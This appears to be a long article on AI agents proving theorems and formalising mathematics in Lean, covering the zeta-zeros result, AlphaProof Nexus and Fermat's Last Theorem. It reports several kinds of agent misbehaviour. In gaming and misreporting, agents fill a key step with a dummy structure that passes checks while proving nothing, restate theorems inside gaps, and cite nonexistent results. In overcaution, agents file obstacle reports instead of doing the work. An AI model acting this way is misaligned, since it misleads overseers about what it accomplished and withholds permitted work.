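| Erdős–Graham irrationality paper | 4 | 111 | 21 hours | $257 |
| Erdős problem 1196 | 1 | 44 | 16 hours | $189 |
| Erdős problems 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 | 71 hours | $624 |

The new system proved all seven target theorems without a `sorry`. On the irrationality paper, it took about three days and filed 16 problem reports, compared with 137 from the old system. Zhang and colleagues had given the Refiner the source and changed the rule for abandoning a lemma. Under the old rule, workers could abandon one if they estimated that its proof would exceed a certain number of lines, and they began citing length instead of finding a real defect. The new rule requires a concrete fault, such as a counterexample. The comparison rests on one run of each version, and it cannot separate the effects of the two changes because they were made together.

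One Worker found a gap in the published paper. The proof used the bound aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every term in a block, but its assumptions allowed one of those terms to fall below the bound. The Refiner weakened a lemma to cover this case and showed that the conclusion still held.

The same safeguards failed on OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. That argument needs a lot of algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacks, and the system's rules forbade the agents from assuming it. The agents instead represented a number field by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file passed every automatic check but proved nothing about number fields. The problem was exposed when the run stalled because the later geometry needed properties that the dummy lacked. A slightly better dummy might not have been exposed this way.

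### Counting zeros through the rank of a matrix

In August 2026, Claude's subagents found and proved a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function during a long run, with no blueprint to work from.

Let N(T) be the number of nontrivial zeros of the zeta function whose height above the real axis is between 0 and T, with a double zero counted twice. Let N₀(T) be the number of these on the critical line. A proven share of c means that, for every ε > 0, N₀(T)/N(T) is at least c − ε once T is large enough. Selberg proved in 1942 that the share is positive, Levinson reached a third in 1974, and Conrey passed two fifths in 1989. Pratt, Robles and colleagues set the record that stood before August in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*. Anthropic quotes 5/12 as 41.6%. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) raises the share to 67.2% and shows that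 the zeros it counts are simple, meaning that none of them is repeated.

The idea starts from an inequality about symmetric matrices. The rank r of such a matrix A is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Its trace, tr A, is their sum, and tr(A²) is the sum of their squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)² ≤ r(λ₁² + … + λᵣ²), or in other words

```
(tr A)² ≤ rank(A) · tr(A²)
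```

The trace and tr(A²) are the first and second moments of the eigenvalues. If tr A = 12 and tr(A²) = 16, the rank must be at least 12²/16 = 9, even if none of the individual eigenvalues are known.

Claude's matrix has about as many rows as there are zeros between heights T and 2T. It is a finite piece of a quadratic form that Weil attached to the zeta function. Every zero contributes a term vvᵀ, where v is a column of numbers. For a zero on the line, v is real, so the term adds at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror pairs with v = a ± ib. Their terms add up to 2(aaᵀ − bbᵀ), so each pair adds at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

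With N zeros in the range, the trace is about N and the second moment is about 4N/3. For N = 12, these are the 12 and 16 from the example. One can calculate the second moment from the primes without knowing where the zeros are.

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument works for the positive eigenvalues alone, so there are at least 9 of them. If k of the 12 zeros are on the line, the others form at most (12 − k)/2 pairs, and the number of positive eigenvalues is at most k + (12 − k)/2. This reaches 9 only if k is at least 6, so at least half of the zeros are on the line, which already beats the old record.

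To reach two thirds, the paper uses an inequality that at first looks worse. Since (x − 1)² ≥ 0, every number satisfies x² ≥ 2x − 1. Adding this up over the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix P that has no negative ones gives rank P ≥ 2 tr P − tr(P²). With the moments 12 and 16 this gives only 8 instead of 9. (Starting from (cx − 1)² and choosing the best c gives back Cauchy–Schwarz.) But because the new bound is linear in the trace, one can treat different parts of a matrix differently. Claude splits A into P, which comes from the simple zeros on the line, and Q, which comes from everything else, and uses x² ≥ 4x − 4 for the positive eigenvalues of Q. If Q has at most b positive eigenvalues, the result is

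```
rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − tr((P + Q)²)
```

The proof needs von Neumann's trace inequality, because the eigenvalues of P and Q do not simply add. Every double zero or mirror pair adds at most one to b and uses up two of the N zeros, so tr P + 2b is at most N. Replacing tr Q by tr A − tr P then gives

```
rank P ≥ 4 tr A − 2(tr P + 2b) − tr(A²) ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3
```

up to errors that are small compared with N. The rank of P cannot exceed the number of simple zeros on the line, so at least two thirds of the zeros are of that kind. A better choice of test function lowers the second moment from 1.3333N to 1.3275N and produces the 67.2%.

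These two moments alone cannot give much more. Eight simple zeros and two double zeros would produce eight eigenvalues of 1 and two of 2, with a trace of 12 and a second moment of 16. If each double zero split into a mirror pair very close to the line, the eigenvalues would hardly change. Higher moments would help, but evaluating them in the relevant range requires unproved conjectures about the primes.

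Much of this was already in the literature. Montgomery obtained two thirds in 1973, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the second moment does not depend on that assumption. Bombieri observed in 2000 that the negative eigenvalues of finite pieces of Weil's form correspond to pairs of zeros off the critical line. Goldston and Suriajaya had identified the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if it were removed. Claude contributed the linear algebra that connects these results.

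In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published that August, James Maynard of Oxford said that the problem had needed a real new idea and that this seemed to be one. He also saw no route from any of these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would allow infinitely many exceptions if they became rare enough. The paper gives another reason. Its inputs also hold for certain functions whose zeros are known not to obey the corresponding hypothesis, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to use something those functions lack.

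### Sixty subagents and a coordinator

All 650 ideas from the first session had failed. The fullest record of the second session is Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from its own logs. No person wrote or edited it, and nobody has independently checked its mathematics, so it is better evidence of who did what than of whether each step was right.

The first session, about ten days earlier, had left a list of 106 ideas that had survived their first tests. The main agent, or coordinator, began the second session by reading the list and concluded that each idea was a known theorem, a restatement of the Riemann hypothesis, a finite numerical check or a near-tautology. From then on it used the list only to tell subagents what not to repeat. According to the account, nothing in the final argument came from those ideas.

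The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote instructions for each subagent, usually including a target, earlier reports to read and its own forecast of the outcome. Most research tasks also came with a control, a function similar to zeta for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. If an argument worked equally well for the control, it could not be a proof. The coordinator launched 60 subagents, and all but two ran:

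| Purpose | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or led nowhere | 30 |
| Referees and other checks | 13 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Material useful to the paper but not to its main proof | 6 |
| The two central arguments | 2 |
| Reviewing the literature | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |

For most of the first day, every attempt failed. One subagent had tried to build an object whose existence would prove the hypothesis, and found that a matrix connected with it had dozens of negative eigenvalues. The coordinator reported this to Sumner as an obstruction. When Sumner asked for more ideas twelve hours later, the coordinator saw a possible use for the obstruction. It reasoned that if negative eigenvalues correspond to zeros off the line, a bound on the eigenvalues might give a bound on the zeros.

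It gave this task to a subagent called E2, which worked for three and a half hours on the night of 3–4 August, according to a transcript that Anthropic published. E2 found that the correct matrix had no negative eigenvalues in the ranges it computed, so it counted the positive ones instead and got one half.

The coordinator told Sumner that "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent three referees to attack different parts of the argument without reading one another's reports. All three concluded that their part held up. Two of them independently found the same false premise in the write-up, and one proposed a repair. A separate subagent, forbidden to read E2's proof, derived the calculation over the primes from scratch and ran into the same false premise. Another read the closest papers in full and worked out that they had got less from the same second moment because they treated its terms one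 at a time, which requires an extra assumption about where the zeros are.

Sumner then asked for two thirds. In its instructions to the next subagent, E2-pairs, the coordinator mentioned the inequality (x − 1)² ≥ 0 but dismissed it as weaker than Cauchy–Schwarz and recommended higher moments. E2-pairs ran numerical experiments that contradicted this advice and, about three hours after it started, saved a five-line proof of the rank inequality to a file. Four minutes later, an infrastructure error ended its run in the middle of a sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line and restarted the subagent, which deduced the result about the zeros in eleven more minutes. If the proof had been only in the subagent's last, unfinished message, the coordinator would have had much less to recover.

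Anthropic credits the encouragement with helping Claude overcome its initial doubts. In his messages, Sumner also asked for new directions when the coordinator had run out of them, set the target of two thirds, and suggested starting points for three early attempts, all of which failed. There was no comparison run without him, so the effect of the encouragement is unknown. One success is also not enough to estimate a success rate for runs of this kind.

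### What a critic from the same model can catch

ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of review part of every round. The team entered it in the second batch of First Proof, where systems had 24 hours to work on ten research problems without human help. GPT-5.5 Pro acts as the author and maintains a proof, a bibliography and research notes that include dead ends. A second copy acts as the critic, reading each version of the proof and listing its gaps. The author can also put questions to a panel of three models or ask a Codex agent to run calculations in SageMath and other algebra programs. The agent was most useful when the author had made a definite claim, and it found counterexamples to several such claims.

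The critic normally keeps the conversation from earlier rounds so that it can follow the author's progress. Every three rounds, the harness replaces it with a new copy that has no memory of the earlier rounds. A proof counts as finished only if a new copy accepts it.

Expert referees accepted ProofCouncil's solutions to six of the ten problems with at most minor revisions, the best result of any team. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented a submission for one problem. On the other nine, GPT-5.5 Pro solved four using a single query per problem, at about $12 each. ProofCouncil solved two more, but cost about $350 per problem, nearly 30 times as much.

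One problem shows why the memory matters. The critic that had followed the work approved a solution in seven rounds, and each time a new copy rejected it. The human referees later judged the solution incomplete. Both critics were the same model, so the first most likely approved it because its context included the earlier arguments.

A new copy still shares the author's other weaknesses. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim that the cited papers did not prove. When Schmitt and colleagues later showed GPT-5.5 Pro the same solution, it partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it asked for major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that nobody had proved the claim. The critic can also wrongly reject a proof, as it did with every version of a third solution that the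 referees accepted.

Misreadings are even harder to catch. Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 results. Five were complete solutions, two were promising, and eight made useful partial progress. The reviewers found no false proof among those that claimed to solve the stated problem, but in two cases ProofCouncil had correctly solved an easier problem. The critic had misread the problem in the same way as the author, so it did not object.

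The referees in the zeta run produced similar evidence. One proved the rank inequality independently in under two minutes, and the paper prints a version of that proof. It gave the two-thirds result a 93% chance of being right, assuming the calculation over the primes was correct. A hostile referee was at least 99% sure of the inequality but only about 40% sure of the whole theorem, because so much depended on that calculation. Three approvals from copies of one model are weaker evidence than three from mathematicians with different training, since the copies may share a mistaken belief about some standard theorem. The coordinator also made mistakes that the referees did not correct. It credited one referee with a repair that another had proposed, and the error went into the draft.

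When the draft was finished, the coordinator wrote, "The next reader should be a person." Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, both at Anthropic, studied the result, compared it with earlier work and independently rederived the argument. Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, outside experts whose results the paper builds on, read the manuscript. Eric Easley of Anthropic directed a Lean formalisation, which passes comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the stated theorem. An earlier version of Anthropic's announcement described the finding without mentioning Aryan, who had first proved the second-moment result without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The current version names Aryan.

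## Writing proofs against the Lean compiler

Lean is a more independent check on a proof than a critic copied from the same model, which shares the author's mistaken beliefs. When a step fails, Lean prints the line number and what remains to be proved, and an agent can use that output to repair the proof, over hundreds of attempts if necessary.

### The compile-and-repair cycle

Take the claim that the square of an odd number is always one more than a multiple of 8. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). Either k or k + 1 is even, so the right-hand side is a multiple of 8. An agent that starts from this argument might first write the following file, with a gap for each of the two facts it needs:

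```
import Mathlib
theorem odd_square (k : ℕ) : 8 ∣ (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have h1 : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (k * (k + 1)) := by sorry
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h2
  rw [h1, hm]
  exact ⟨m, by ring⟩
```

The sign ∣ means "divides", and each `have` introduces an intermediate claim. The last three lines combine the claims by writing the even number k(k + 1) as m + m, substituting this into the goal, and using 4(m + m) = 8m. The file compiles with a warning about `sorry`, so the agent knows that the theorem follows if the two claims are true, and it can work on each one separately.

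For the first gap, the obvious choice is `ring`, a tactic that proves identities by multiplying everything out. It fails here, with an error like this one (the exact wording varies between versions of Lean):

```
OddSquare.lean:3:55: error: unsolved goals
k : ℕ
⊢ 1 + k * 4 + k ^ 2 * 4 - 1 = k * 4 + k ^ 2 * 4
```

The line after ⊢ is the remaining goal. Both sides are multiplied out correctly and are plainly equal. But k is a natural number, and in Lean the subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The usual rules for minus signs therefore do not apply, and `ring` does not cancel the 1. The agent can infer from the message that its algebra is right and that only the subtraction blocks the proof. It can prove the identity without a minus sign and then cancel the 1 separately.

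The second gap needs no new proof. A search of Mathlib for the statement that a product of consecutive natural numbers is even finds `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`, the lemma that completed the earlier example. The finished file compiles without warnings:

```
import Mathlib
theorem odd_square (k : ℕ) : 8 ∣ (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1 := by
  have h0 : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := by ring
  have h1 : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by
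    rw [h0, Nat.add_sub_cancel]
  have h2 : Even (k * (k + 1)) := Nat.even_mul_succ_self k
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h2
  rw [h1, hm]
  exact ⟨m, by ring⟩
```

Agents go through the same steps on harder theorems, where filling a single gap can take hours. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics in Lean, notes that compiler errors can also reveal that a lemma does not exist, a term has the wrong type or a hypothesis does not match. Searching before proving saves work. The system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) has a cheap agent first search Mathlib and write a memo with the exact form of each useful lemma. A more expensive agent attempts the proof only if the memo makes the route look feasible.

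When a gap is too large, the agent splits it again. In *LEVER* (2026), the agent proves small lemmas immediately and leaves larger ones open as new goals. Each goal gets its own conversation, which begins with a condensed version of the parent conversation so that the agent knows why it needs the lemma. The agent can also report that a goal is false, so that it doesn't spend days on an impossible step. Once every goal has a proof, the harness assembles them into one file for the kernel to check.

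### A coding agent with no special prover

Many earlier Lean systems relied on models trained specifically to write formal proofs. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) instead connected Claude Code to a set of Lean tools, without training a model. The tools let the agent inspect the proof state at any point in a file, compile a fragment, try several tactics on the same goal and search Mathlib. Two more tools consult other models. In the first, an informal prover, one copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes an ordinary proof and another checks it, for up to 20 rounds. The second lets Claude ask for advice when it gets stuck.

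The agent attempted the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest, from formal statements that another team had prepared. Running Claude Opus 4.5 without internet search, it proved all twelve. AxiomProver, a closed system, had done the same, while Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved eleven and Aristotle ten. Liu, Zhou and colleagues budgeted about $50 for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for another, roughly $1,800 in all, but they describe these amounts as a guide to relative effort rather than exact accounts.

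The agent solved eleven of the twelve problems with the informal prover, but only four without it. The remaining problem, A5, requires proving that one kind of permutation is the most numerous, and the agent kept getting stuck on the central lemma. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the context had grown too long, so they gave the lemma to a subagent, with an informal hint from GPT-5.2. The problem still took 34 hours and 3,263 lines of Lean.

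The compiler may be more important than it looks from these figures. Claude could see the error messages in every version, but it often lacked a clear proof in words. The informal prover also added a second strong model, so the increase from four to eleven does not measure the value of a more elaborate harness alone.

The paper describes the ability to swap the base model without any training as a major advantage of this design. But all its results come from Opus 4.5, so it does not measure what a swap would change.

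Competition problems are short and have known solutions. For a longer test, a mathematician on the team used the agent to formalise his own preprint on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound certain integrals. In less than two weeks of intermittent work, he, a Lean expert and the agent wrote more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. It also found that one lemma was false as stated for a space of dimension zero, and added the missing condition.

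### An informal search and a long formalisation

Finding a proof and formalising it can be very different jobs, so a team at Peking University and other institutions built a separate agent for each (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*). Rethlas, which runs on Codex with GPT-5.4, searches for a proof in ordinary language. Archon, which runs on Claude Code, then translates the proof into Lean.

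They tried the pair on a question D. D. Anderson posed in 2014 about Noetherian local rings. Such a ring has a single maximal ideal m, whose powers m, m², m³, … act as shrinking neighbourhoods of zero. The ring is weakly quasi-complete if every decreasing sequence of ideals whose intersection is zero eventually fits inside each of these neighbourhoods. It is quasi-complete if a similar condition holds for every decreasing sequence of ideals, whatever their intersection. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

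Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. Its first searches produced a simpler target, a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. It then drafted three plans, two of which failed. While working on those two, it followed up a related line of research with a search engine for mathematical statements and found a theorem by Jensen that is not obviously connected to Anderson's question. The theorem describes which complete rings are completions of a ring that has unique factorisation and a further property that makes it weakly quasi-complete.

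Rethlas chose T to be the ring of power series in x, y and z with the relation x² = yz. Because of that relation, T lacks unique factorisation, so it has a prime ideal of height one that no single element generates. The part of this ideal that lies in A has a single generator, a, because A has unique factorisation. The quotient of A by a is the one Rethlas needed. A second copy of the agent checked the argument and accepted it.

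Archon then spent about 80 hours on the formalisation, more than 100 times as long. The result has 19,448 lines across 42 files and includes results from six earlier papers that Mathlib did not contain. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day, so this would be several months of work. The run used about 70% of the weekly allowance on each of three $200-a-month Claude Code subscriptions. People helped only by downloading paywalled papers.

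Much of the extra length came from steps that the papers cover only briefly. Jensen's construction builds a ring in infinitely many stages, and the source gives little more than the instruction to define the stages recursively and take unions at the limits. In Lean, Archon had to specify what each stage contains and prove that every step preserves the required properties. Its first version relied on Zorn's lemma, which shows that an object exists but gives little control over how it is built, and on a countability assumption that does not follow from the standard axioms. Archon found both problems itself and rewrote the construction over several sessions.

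In long repair sessions, the record of failed attempts and pessimistic notes also made the agent less likely to keep working on a difficult lemma. Ju and colleagues therefore split Archon into two agents. One writes Lean, and when it gets stuck, the other, which has a fresh context, reads the first agent's diagnosis and sets a new task.

They also measured the effect of a little human help. When three gaps remained, all related to one technical claim, they copied the project and gave the agent working on one copy a page of mathematical suggestions. That agent closed the gaps in 2 hours 12 minutes, while the unassisted agent took 3 hours 43 minutes. The assisted agent used some of the intermediate facts in the suggestions but did not follow the suggested route. With only one run of each kind, the size of the difference is uncertain.

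### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much larger experiment, in which its system, AlphaProof Nexus, searched for proofs in Lean from the start. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave the system every Erdős problem stated in Formal Conjectures, a public collection that had 353 such statements in early February. The system proved or disproved nine of them, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, although some of the nine are parts or variants of the original problems.

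They also tested the system on 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Gemini had selected and written in Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition produced the correct first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures (8.9%) that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved. *OEIS Open* (2026) later used the same 492 conjectures as a benchmark for other agents.

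AlphaProof Nexus is more restricted than a terminal agent. Its subagents, which run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, have no general shell. They can edit the marked parts of a Lean file, and the harness compiles the file after each edit and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end of a session, which can include dozens of edits, the subagent writes down what it has learned as a comment in the file, and a new session continues from there. The team built four variants of this arrangement:

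| Agent | Design |
|---|---|
| A | Separate subagents edit and compile, without sharing anything |
| B | Agent A, with AlphaProof available to prove or disprove individual gaps |
| C | Subagents share a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks |
| D | Agent C, with AlphaProof |

AlphaProof is DeepMind's earlier prover for olympiad problems, trained by reinforcement learning. Agents C and D rank unfinished proofs because Lean does not measure how promising they are. Copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash compare seven attempts at a time, and the harness converts the results into ratings like those of chess players. Subagents usually continue from highly rated attempts, but sometimes from ones that others have neglected.

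Agent D produced the nine results. One of them, Erdős problem 125, shows how splitting a goal can help. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set with the same property in base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, make up more than some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to N for all large N.

The answer is no. Removing the last k digits of a leaves another number in A, and the removed part is at most (3ᵏ − 1)/2, the number with k ones in base 3. Removing the last m digits of b works the same way, and the removed part is at most (4ᵐ − 1)/3. If k and m are chosen so that 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are both close to some number M, then a + b is close to M times a smaller sum of the same kind, plus a remainder of at most about M/2 + M/3 = 5M/6. The fraction of numbers that are sums therefore falls to about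 5/6 of its value between N and MN. The step can be repeated with larger powers because log 4/log 3 is irrational, so powers of 3 and 4 come as close to each other as needed, relative to their size. The fraction up to these increasing scales therefore tends to zero.

In an example session from Tsoukalas and colleagues, the subagent first left the whole density claim as one gap. AlphaProof closed the three easier gaps but failed on this one. The subagent judged the claim too large and split off two lemmas, one about finding powers of 3 and 4 that nearly match and one about the sums at that scale. AlphaProof then closed every gap.

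The input file can also leave a value blank for the agent to choose. The team left the step sizes of an optimisation algorithm open, and the agent found a schedule for them and proved that the algorithm converges faster than earlier work had shown. On a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked. With Knuth's graph problem, by contrast, a program found the rule and a person wrote the proof.

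### How much scaffolding is necessary?

After agent D had proved nine statements, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the other agents on them. Agent A, which is little more than a model and a compiler, also proved all nine. It was cheaper than D on most of them, but on problems 125 and 138 D cost between a fifth and half as much as A. They had not expected agent A's success, because simple loops performed poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They attribute the change to better language models and the value of compiler feedback.

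Replacing the model made a larger difference than removing the scaffolding. With Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite, agent A proved none of the nine in 100 attempts at each. Flash with AlphaProof also failed, as did AlphaProof alone. The Putnam experiment lacked this kind of comparison, although this one only replaces a strong model with weaker ones.

The shared pool appears to help mainly when many subagents work at once, since a version of D with a single subagent did worse than the simple agent. The extra components therefore seem to save money on some difficult problems rather than make the proofs possible.

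However, the nine statements were chosen because agent D had already solved them, and nobody reports running agent A on the other 344. Agent A might have solved some that D missed, since results varied widely between runs, or it might have solved fewer than nine if it had searched the whole collection with the same budget. It had 100 attempts at each problem, which is reasonable when another agent has already found a proof, but doing the same for all 353 would take 35,300 attempts. The figure of a few hundred dollars per success also excludes what D spent on the problems it failed to solve.

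The experiment is a reason to try a plain loop with a strong model before building anything more elaborate, but it does not show that the plain loop would have made the same discoveries at the same cost.

### Where the cycle breaks down

Compiler feedback gives little indication of whether an unfinished proof is any closer to completion. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated attempts on problems that agent D had failed to solve, they often found almost all the difficulty in a single `sorry`, attached to a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The agent did this even when told not to. Such a file compiles and looks well organised. In other attempts, the agent left gaps for results that it said were in the literature but that did not exist. The gap is visible in both kinds of file, so neither can pass as a finished proof, but an agent can spend a long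 time polishing the parts around it.

Theory missing from Mathlib is a harder limit. The library has more than 267,000 theorems, but its coverage is uneven. AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where the library is well developed. When Ju and colleagues chose problems from the first batch of First Proof for Archon, they ruled out five of the ten because Mathlib lacked too much of the background, including parts of representation theory and symplectic geometry. The unit-distance proof was beyond the agents in *LeanMarathon* for the same reason.

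An agent can sometimes find a way round a gap in Mathlib. Archon needed a fact about unique factorisation that the published proof derives from the theory of Krull domains. Mathlib does not have that theory, so Archon used a criterion of Kaplansky's that none of its reference papers state explicitly. On one First Proof problem, it replaced the residue theorem of complex analysis with an algebraic argument. Two of the First Proof problems took 50 and 30 hours and cost about $1,200 and $750, and one of them needed a single sentence of advice from a person.

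Some arguments are long in Lean even when the library has everything they need. Mathematicians move between real numbers and nonnegative real numbers without comment, but Lean treats them as different types. In the Brascamp–Lieb project, this conversion made Liu, Zhou and colleagues' agent fail completely on one proof, which it finished once the researchers had dealt with the conversion in advance. *OpenProver* (2026), which describes another Lean agent, notes that formalisation is often harder than finding the informal proof. In an extreme case, Archon spent 80 hours on formalisation after a 45-minute search for the proof.

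A correct proof can also take the compiler too long to check. Lean counts internal steps, called heartbeats, as it checks a proof, and stops at 200,000 unless the user raises the limit. One proof in the tensor-network project needed 1.6 million. Splitting it into smaller lemmas reduced the count to 250,000, which is still above the default limit.

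## Dividing a large formal proof among many agents

Splitting a proof into lemmas also lets several agents work on it at once. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in eleven days. At the pace of its earlier formalisation, Archon would need about six years to write that many lines. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the agents' task was to translate a very long existing argument without disrupting each other's work.

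### A theorem and its prerequisites

The theorem in the odd-square file relied only on the statements of its two unproved claims. Similarly, one agent can rely on a lemma's statement while another is still trying to prove the lemma.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, give a richer example, Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. Take the corners of an n-dimensional cube and choose more than half of them. The theorem says that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, any five of the eight corners include one with at least two chosen neighbours, since √3 is about 1.7. (Four corners can avoid each other completely.) The proof cites four lemmas about a matrix with one row for each corner:

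```
Some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours
├── 1. Half of the matrix's eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n
├── 2. After deleting d rows and the matching columns, the largest
│      eigenvalue is at least the (d+1)-th largest of the original
├── 3. The largest eigenvalue is at most the largest number of neighbours
└── 4. The entries are ±1 where the cube has an edge and 0 elsewhere
```

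To prove the theorem, we keep only the rows and columns of the chosen corners. This deletes at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of the 2ⁿ rows, so by lemma 2 the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of the original. By lemma 1 the latter is √n, and lemmas 3 and 4 turn this lower bound on the eigenvalue into a lower bound on the number of neighbours.

An agent can write this argument in Lean before anyone has proved the lemmas, and another agent can prove lemma 2 without knowing its connection to cubes. Once every lemma has a proof, the theorem follows with no further work. Each lemma can have prerequisites of its own, so the graph can grow to thousands of statements. It must not contain a loop, because two lemmas could each have a valid proof from the other and both still be false.

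### A textbook in a week

In April 2026, a team led by FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, published a formalisation of a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) selected 340 theorems and definitions as targets, and their agents formalised all of them in one week. The result was about 130,000 lines of Lean with 5,900 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems).

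The agents, about 30,000 in all, were separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5, each with one small task. Some wrote a chapter's definitions and statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Others filled in the proofs or dealt with problems that earlier agents had reported. A change could enter the shared code only after two more agents had reviewed it, one comparing the statements with the book and the other judging the quality of the code. About 3,500 of the runs ended with a change being added to the shared code.

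Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at $100,000, or about $200 a page, and believe a team of human experts would cost at least as much in salaries. As a rough check, at Ju and colleagues' rate of 150 to 250 lines a day, one person would need between 520 and 870 working days to write 130,000 lines, so the agents cost $115 to $190 for each of those days. A person might have needed fewer lines, which would reduce the agents' cost advantage. But about half of the input tokens went to runs cut short by restarts, and Gloeckle's team thinks the same approach could cost three to ten times less.

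The agents had more trouble with definitions than with proofs. Three chapters each defined the same kind of partition separately, and an attempt to unify the definitions briefly added a fourth. The Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for swapping neighbouring numbers in a table, was harder, and the book takes five pages to define it. Two agents defined it differently, and both got it wrong. Other agents then proved every lemma that happened to be true under the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definitions. Lean could not flag the error because the proofs were valid for the definitions as written.

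Agents also began proving theorems that the book only mentions in passing, despite instructions not to. When the rules for reporting obstacles were strict, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", documenting why their work was blocked instead of doing it. More than 4,600 runs ended with a report that the task had to wait for something else. The harness put such tasks back in the queue without recording what they were waiting for. Gloeckle and colleagues list a dependency graph among the main improvements still to make. They paused the whole run a few times to have an agent write an in-depth report on what was holding up each target.

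### What Prove2Me stores

Chen and colleagues' platform, Prove2Me, keeps such a graph on a server. Each theorem has an entry with a plain-language description and a Lean statement, which nobody can change after publication. Proofs are in separate files, and the server compiles each one against the statements it cites, even if those statements have no proofs yet.

This separation saves a lot of computation. In an ordinary Lean project, a change to one file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. On Prove2Me, a new proof doesn't require recompiling anything that depends on it. The descriptions let an agent search for an existing theorem before writing another version of it.

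An agent can also submit a disproof, a proof of the statement's negation. In the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent used a lemma in part of its argument that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof.

By the end of July 2026, contributors had used the platform to formalise material from a textbook on bandit algorithms. Six agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days, on two subscriptions that cost $400 in total. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing this with the cost of the combinatorics book, which appears 250 times higher, because a flat-rate subscription doesn't measure the computing used, the books differ, and the agents ran on newer models. They say only an experiment with the same model in different harnesses could separate the platform's contribution from the model's.

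### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. The modern proof starts by supposing that there is a solution for some prime exponent p and uses it to build an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), known as the Frey curve. Three large results then lead to a contradiction:

- Barry Mazur's work shows that a certain system of symmetries of the curve, its mod p representation, does not break into simpler pieces.
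- Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many points the curve has modulo each prime.
- Kenneth Ribet's theorem uses both facts to produce another modular form, of weight 2 and level 2. No form of the required kind exists at that level, so there was no solution to begin with.

Each result rests on its own large body of theory, so agents could work on all three at once.

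The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. About 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from these attempts. The company credits the later success to Prove2Me, whose graph showed agents what to prove next and let them work in parallel. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, adds that the agents had duplicated work without a shared graph. Both organizations have an interest in the platform, since Tianyi Peng, who started the Fermat project at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia group that developed it.

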